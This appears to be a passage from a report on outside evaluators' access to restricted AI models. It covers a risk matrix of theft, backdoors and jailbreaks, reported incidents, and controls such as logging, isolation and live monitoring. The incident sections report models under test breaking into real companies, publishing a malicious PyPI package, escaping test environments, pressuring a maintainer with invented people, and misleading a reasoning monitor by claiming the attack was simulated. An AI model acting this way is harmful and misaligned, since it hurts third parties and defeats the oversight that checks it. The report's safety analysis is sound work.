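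The number of people with access is a better argument against wide use of a restricted model than against testing it. On the invented figure, adding six evaluators to 2,000 existing users raises the yearly chance of a leak from 63.2% to 63.3%. The risk from evaluators depends more on how deep their access goes than on how many of them there are.

### RUSI's map of the risks

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which risks each kind of access creates. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and civil society. Some of these experts and others then reviewed drafts. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much outsiders may see, but the paper argues against blanket restriction. It covers only closed models and considers access for evaluation companies and independent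 researchers, not for regulators or the police.

The paper sorts the risks into seven categories and gives real examples of each:

| Category | What happens | Example | Whose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training a replica on the model's answers | OpenAI said the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have trained on its models' outputs | Customers' |
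| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the model was made to build a similar one | US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing plans of its AI data centres | An employee's |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor | WormGPT, a criminals' chatbot built on an open-weight model | Anyone's |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards of an unaltered model | EchoLeak, a flaw that let a hostile email extract data through Microsoft's Copilot | Anyone's who could email a victim |
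| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | The weights of Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023 after Meta shared them with approved researchers | Outside researchers' |
| Credential compromise | Someone uses a stolen login | Thieves took tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to copy Salesforce customers' data | A supplier's |
| Access persistence | Access continues after it should have ended | An Anthropic contractor left a folder of training guidance open to the public | A contractor's |

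An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers the harm that may follow from any of these.

Only the LLaMA leak began with access that a developer gave to outside researchers. Independent researchers found EchoLeak, so that case partly supports outside testing. Hurel and colleagues say their examples are not specific to evaluations and that some of the threats they describe are still theoretical.

Their matrix then rates eight kinds of access against each risk. "High" means that the access is the main way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes little. These are the ratings for two of the eight:

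| Risk | Querying the model | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | High |

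The two cells for model manipulation show the clearest contrast between levels of access. Someone who can change a model's internals could poison it, plant a backdoor or remove its safety controls, and everyone who later used that copy would get the altered version. The risk does not apply to someone who can only send prompts, because they cannot alter the model.

The ratings for jailbreaks are easier to misread. Querying gets a "high" because people jailbreak models with prompts. But once a model is on sale, any attacker can prompt it, so one more honest tester adds almost nothing to that danger. A developer deciding whether to admit someone needs to know how much danger that person would add, and the matrix rates only what each kind of access makes possible. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and want to refine them with data from real incidents.

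### What has gone wrong so far

The Mythos Preview case comes closest to what advocates of restriction fear. Quiroz-Gutierrez, drawing on a Bloomberg report, writes that one member of the Discord group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined this person's access with information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, and guessed where the model was. Its members reportedly used the model from then on, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later.

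On April 22, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that the activity had gone beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* attributes the access to a chain of breaches at suppliers, one of which allegedly began with fake security credentials.

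If these reports are right, the weak point was a supplier, and stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have helped. Lindner's conclusion that China must already have the model too doesn't follow, because the Discord group had a contractor among its members. But a foreign intelligence service could also recruit a contractor, and it would keep its access secret.

Outside testers have also been involved in another kind of failure, in which the model under test attacked real organisations, though nobody stole anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises run in environments belonging to the evaluation company Irregular. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards and with prompts stating that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

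In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, also in an evaluation that Irregular had built.

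Such events are hard to catch with spot checks. The first three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that existing monitors flag most of what a model does in a hacking exercise, because the task is to attack things. Irregular also says that a few of its customers were affected, and that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. It does not blame the deadlines, but a tester with two days has little time to check that the environment is sealed.

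Government testers have had incidents too. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' filters off. In ten runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it.

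Keeping tests inside the company would not have removed this danger, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing. Those models had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment. Irregular's environment was already open, so better checks there would have been enough.

There seems to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of an outside evaluator passing a restricted model, a login or an unpublished jailbreak to attackers. This is only mildly reassuring, because few evaluators have had deep access, so most had little to leak. Hurel and colleagues also note that disclosure of incidents remains limited, so some incidents may have stayed private.

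One tester's mistake can cause other testers to lose access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused all outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents, and paused its own only briefly. It resumed the outside evaluations once it had written new rules for partners.

### Protections and what they cost testers

**Time-limited accounts** expire on an agreed date, so a forgotten login can't be used a year later. The technology is ordinary, auditors in other industries already work this way, and the current embedded assessments at OpenAI have fixed terms. But once an account expires, the evaluator can't finish a test that has overrun or recheck a result that a reader questions. Charnock and colleagues stress that replication needs stable access to the same model, even after a newer one has replaced it.

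**Least privilege** means giving each person only the access their job requires. Developers apply it to their own staff as well. In 2026, Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. An evaluator under this rule has to say in advance what she will need. If she later finds something odd and wants the training data to explain it, she has to ask again, and the developer may refuse.

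**Logging** records who connected and what they did, but it reduces evaluators' privacy. A developer that reads the logs learns the evaluators' test questions and could train its next model on them. Logs can also be unreliable. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has asked partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run live and be able to stop it. When Anthropic tried its own monitors on the earlier incidents, the ones that block actions live caught them reliably. Another kind, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI attack because it relied on the model's written statement that everything was simulated.

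Testers also use **isolation**. Anthropic's rules call for a sealed test environment with no internet by default, and for partners to keep the keys to the model outside it. Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. Isolation makes tests less realistic. Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so an exercise without it may not show what a model could do for them.

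**On-site work** keeps sensitive material in the developer's building, where screened visitors use company equipment. METR's staff at Anthropic work partly this way, and METR also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The arrangement suits small teams that can travel, but it would be expensive for a university group abroad. Visitors also depend on the developer for every tool they use.

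**Structured access** means working with a model through an interface, like the one Casper and colleagues want for white-box tests, without holding the weights. Some developers already sell fine-tuning this way, but a full set of white-box tools for a closed frontier model is still a proposal. Testers can run only what the interface supports, and they may have to wait for an engineer to add an unusual experiment.

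Such an interface can also reveal more than its designer intended. A language model's last step uses a fixed table to turn an internal list of h numbers into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 word fragments. The sets of scores can therefore vary in only h independent ways, however many a tester collects. She can work out h by counting those ways, and h is a clue to the model's size. Charnock and colleagues mention this kind of reverse-engineering as a risk of giving testers word probabilities.

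**Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. The developer could load its model and the evaluator could load her tests. Each would see only the agreed results, so the evaluator couldn't investigate anything surprising in them. **Zero-knowledge proofs** are a mathematical alternative that would let a developer prove that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model. Both are still prototypes for this purpose. Charnock and colleagues say that both must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate, and that enclaves still need all the parties online at once.

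### Ten days of fine-tuning

Suppose a team of four evaluators wants to know whether further training would bring out hacking skills that a new model doesn't show when prompted. They ask for ten days of fine-tuning access without filters. RUSI's matrix classes this as changing the model's internals, the kind of access with the highest overall risk. But that category covers everything from fine-tuning through an interface to editing the weights directly, and the evaluators only need to fine-tune through an interface.

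| Risk | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model reaches customers | The developer makes a separate copy and deletes it on day ten | A mistake by the developer's own staff |
| Someone takes the weights | The evaluators train through an interface and never hold them | Whatever a person can infer from the outputs |
| A thief uses an evaluator's login | Hardware keys, and accounts that expire on day ten | A theft during the ten days that monitoring misses |
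| An evaluator uses the copy for a real attack | Vetting, logs and a cap on requests | A few harmful requests that look like part of the test |
| The model attacks someone by itself | A sealed environment, a written scope and live monitoring | An unknown flaw in the environment |
| The findings leak | The records stay on the developer's systems | What four people remember |

The problem in the last row may be the hardest to fix. The evaluators will learn which training examples unlock the ability, and they will still know this after their access expires. An attacker who learned it from them could use those examples on the closed model only if its developer also sold fine-tuning to the public, but could try them on an open-weight model.

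Using the earlier invented figure, four evaluators with access for ten days would add about a one in 18,000 chance of a leak, compared with one in 40 from 50 of the developer's staff who can use a similar copy all year. Even if each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, the added chance would be one in 1,800. This comparison slightly understates the risk from evaluators because it assumes that risk grows with time, and someone who came to steal would need only an afternoon.

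The controls also limit how much evaluators can test. Ten days is at most half the time that Charnock and colleagues propose, and one failed training run could use up three of those days. The developer could keep the finished copy in locked storage instead of deleting it, so that evaluators could apply to rerun a disputed result. But it would then have one more dangerous file to guard.

A more cautious developer could run the fine-tuning itself on the evaluators' examples and send back only the scores. Evaluators would then have no login to the altered model that someone could steal. But they would have to hand over their examples and trust the developer's account of how it trained and tested the model.
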